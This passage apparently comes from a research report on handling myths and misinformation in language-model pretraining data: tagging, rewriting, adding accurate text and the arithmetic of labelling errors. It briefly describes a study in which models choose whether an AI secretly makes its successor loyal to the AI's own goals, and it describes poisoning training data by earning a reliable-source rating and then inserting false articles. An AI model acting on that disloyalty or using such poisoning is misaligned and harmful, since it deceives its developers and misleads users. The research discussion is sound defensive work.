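Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was the most toxic. With weak steering, it was the least toxic in the table, and its loss was lower than either tagged model's. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on it. Afterwards, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text was too high.

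So a developer may be able to keep bad text, leave it untagged and deal with it later. But the comparison is unfair to tagging, because the tagged models appear to have trained on the clean corpus, which had little toxic text to mark. A fairer comparison would add a model trained with tags on data that is 10% from 4chan.

The biology results seem to conflict with this, because there the models trained on no harmful material were the safest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity is a tendency that a model may need to understand in order to avoid. A myth involves both, since a model can know what people say about mirrors and also tend to repeat it as fact. Tagging is meant to keep the knowledge and suppress the tendency, so if they are right, filtering is the wrong tool for most myths. It might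 suit a false claim that hardly anyone has heard of, which a model would seldom need to correct.

### Rewriting the claim

Developers can also rewrite bad text instead of deleting it. Maini and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite unsafe web text as podcasts, classroom lectures and other formats, totaling more than 100 billion tokens. They wanted every sentence to be safe and informative on its own.

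That rule would matter a lot for myths. A warning at the top of a page leaves the sentence "Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" intact, and training still raises its probability. A rewritten version could say "Smashing a mirror doesn't cause bad luck, though an old superstition links it to seven years of misfortune." The model would then learn about the superstition without ever training on the bare assertion.

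In the closest test on real misinformation, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on posts about the Australian bushfires. Models trained on corrected posts repeated the false claim far less often than models trained on the originals. The experiment was small and covered one story, but its result is more encouraging than the results for warnings. The wording of a correction probably matters, since plain denials only partly protected the model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

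A rewriter can also lose information. One page in Maini and colleagues' examples identifies a postcard as showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the printed part of the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, with no mention of the place or year. Rewritten text also no longer sounds like the people who believe the claim, so a model trained only on rewrites might fail to recognise a myth in an ordinary post. Tagging leaves the original text unchanged. Rewriting also requires accurate information about each claim, just as labelling does.

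### Adding accurate text

A developer could also leave the myths in place and add documents that get the facts right. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared adding text with filtering, though they studied how AI systems behave, not myths. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave each one thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

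The filter removed about 9% of pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. The added documents were synthetic and made up about 1% of the tokens. They described AI systems choosing either well or badly in similar scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios not covered |
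|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about bad choices | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good choices | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, and that the filtered data contained almost no such examples. A page that states a myth and explains why it is wrong has the same structure.

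The documents also worked when they were added late. When they appeared only in the final 1% of training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, the model chose badly 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to myths. The documents described how an AI assistant behaves, and the model was then tested in that role. A myth such as the bad luck from breaking a mirror has no similar connection to the model's idea of itself. There were also about 2,800 documents for each scenario they covered. A developer could produce that many for each of a few hundred famous myths, but hardly for every false claim on the web.

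Simple frequency matching would also require a lot of text. If 56 of 100 passages assert the myth, the developer would have to add 1,020 passages that don't assert it to bring the rate down to 5%. Fewer accurate documents might be enough if they came near the end of training, where Tice and colleagues found the largest effects on base models.

### Who could supply the tags

Even with source metadata, somebody has to decide which sites are reliable. Developers already make similar lists. For *Command A* (2025), a commercial language model, they removed domains known for sexual content, then ran a classifier over the remaining text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and personal data. A domain list is easy to apply, but *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that domain and keyword lists can discard a lot of usable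 text. Tagging from the same list would at least keep that text in the corpus.

In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) suggest three ways to deal with false claims. Developers could give more weight to authoritative sources on sensitive topics. Classifiers could detect warning signs, such as a medical page that mostly cites obscure journals. Fact-checking organisations such as Africa Check could supply verdicts on particular claims, and the researchers think developers who rely on these verdicts should help pay for the fact-checking. The researchers propose these methods mainly for filtering and weighting, but the same judgements could serve as tags.

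Some of these judgements apply to a whole site, some to a document and others to a single claim. For example, a fact-checking page can be accurate as a whole even though it quotes a myth to refute it.

| What the tag describes | Likely supplier | The fact-checking page | A myth on a usually reliable site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source | A rating organisation or a developer's own list | Reliable | Reliable, which is wrong |
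| The document | A classifier | May look like the myth it discusses | Unreliable, if the classifier notices |
| The claim | A fact-check database or a language model | Quotation false, correction true | False, if someone has checked it |

The source tag handles this page best because it doesn't depend on the content. The document tag is the least dependable. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 253,000 web pages that labels each page as safe, toxic or "topical", a middle label for pages that deal with a harmful subject. Even with that label, most of the pages it wrongly flagged as toxic were ones that reported on harmful things. A classifier would probably mislabel fact-checks of myths in the same way.

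Claim tags are the most precise, but they require matching database entries to passages of text. "Vaccines cause autism" might appear as a joke, a question or a quotation. A language model could do the matching, but this would take a lot of compute, and the model would still have to classify whether the writer endorses the claim. A sensible compromise would be to use the source tag by default and override it only where a fact-checker has examined the claim.

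### What a wrong tag costs

Suppose the labeller makes a mistake on 6 of the 60 passages from myth-repeating sites and gives them the reference tag. These 6 assert the myth 90% of the time, which adds 5.4 assertions to the 2 already under that tag. There are now 7.4 assertions in 46 passages, so the ideal rate under the reference tag rises from 5% to about 16%. If e is the share of myth-repeating passages that get the reference tag,

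$$p(\text{assert} \mid \text{reference tag}) = \frac{2 + 54e}{40 + 60e}$$

An error rate of 1% gives about 6%, and one of 50% gives about 41%. So a labeller that catches nine in ten myth-repeating passages still leaves the model asserting the myth three times as often as it should.

Giving a reference passage the unreliable tag does much less harm than the opposite mistake. If 4 of the 40 reference passages get the unreliable tag at random, the rate under the reference tag stays at 5%. The model may learn less from those 4 passages, but their content remains in the corpus. A developer should therefore apply the reference tag sparingly.

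Filtering is just as sensitive as tagging to missed passages. A filter that misses 6 of the 60 passages leaves the same 46 passages and the same 16%. Wrongly flagging good passages does more harm with filtering, because the filter deletes them. But tagging has a risk that filtering avoids, because the 54 correctly tagged passages stay in the data and may still influence the model.

This arithmetic assumes the errors are spread evenly over myths. A labelling model is more likely to be right about most claims and consistently wrong about a few. If there are ten myths with 100 passages each, and the labeller mistakes one myth for fact and gives all 60 of its myth-repeating passages the reference tag, the overall error rate is again 10%. Nine of the myths stay at 5%, but the tenth is back at 56%.

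The second pattern is the dangerous one for a model that always gives the most probable answer. If such a model can only assert the myth or not assert it, a 16% rate of assertion becomes zero and a 56% rate becomes 100%. A labeller's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and the developer should check the labels claim by claim, at least for claims that could hurt someone.

Wrong tags could also do more harm than you would expect from the frequencies. The more often a tag is right, the more a model may rely on it when it is wrong, as Pythia did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

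### Contested and changing claims

Some claims can't be labelled true or false because experts disagree or the evidence is thin. A control token with only two values forces the labeller to pick a side, and the model would then learn to associate that side's position with reliable text. FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that Ferentinos and colleagues describe, has a third label for claims with too little evidence either way, and tags could include one too. For disputed questions, a prose note on who holds which view is probably better still, because it doesn't require anyone to settle the dispute.

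Political topics are harder to tag. Ferentinos and colleagues advise caution about intervening in them, because a model's output should reflect what people really argue about. Tagging one party's claims as unreliable could distort how the model represents those arguments, even if the labeller meant only to mark errors.

Other claims are accepted at one time and not at another. In February 2020, the CDC did not recommend face masks for healthy members of the public, and in April it recommended cloth face coverings. Pages with the old advice are still on the web, and a source tag doesn't distinguish them from pages with the new advice. Adding the date, as Grover's metadata did for news articles, would help. Finetuning is unlikely to fix the problem completely. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks from years before or after their pretraining text, even after finetuning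 on data from the right year.

A tag that describes a text, such as its web address, is easier to correct after training than one that judges it, such as a good or bad token. If a site loses its good reputation after training, a developer who used web addresses can put a different address in the prompt. A developer who used good and bad tokens has to train the model further, because the old judgment is already in the weights. Filtering is even less flexible, because the model has never seen the deleted text.

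### Sources that game their rating

Once a reference tag affects what a widely used model says, people will try to get one. Ferentinos and colleagues describe governments, companies and fraudsters who already try to influence training data, and mention early research suggesting that a fairly small number of documents can poison a model of any size. A site's owner could publish accurate articles for years, earn the tag, and then add a few false ones on the subject they care about. If tags are assigned by source, the false articles would look as reliable as the rest of the site.

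The easiest targets are data voids, which is Ferentinos and colleagues' term for subjects with very little text. In the example of 100 passages, honest reference sites dilute the 6 that slipped through, but an obscure subject may have no honest passages. If a campaign writes the only six passages on a subject and gets them the reference tag, the ideal model asserts the claim as often as the campaign does.

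Ferentinos and colleagues suggest flagging subjects that mainly low-ranked sites discuss. A developer could also withhold the reference tag from any claim that only one source makes, or that appears on several new sites at once. Honest reports of new discoveries would also lose the tag, so the model would learn some true things late. Fact-checkers could tell these reports from false claims, but the developer may have to train the model before the fact-checkers have looked.
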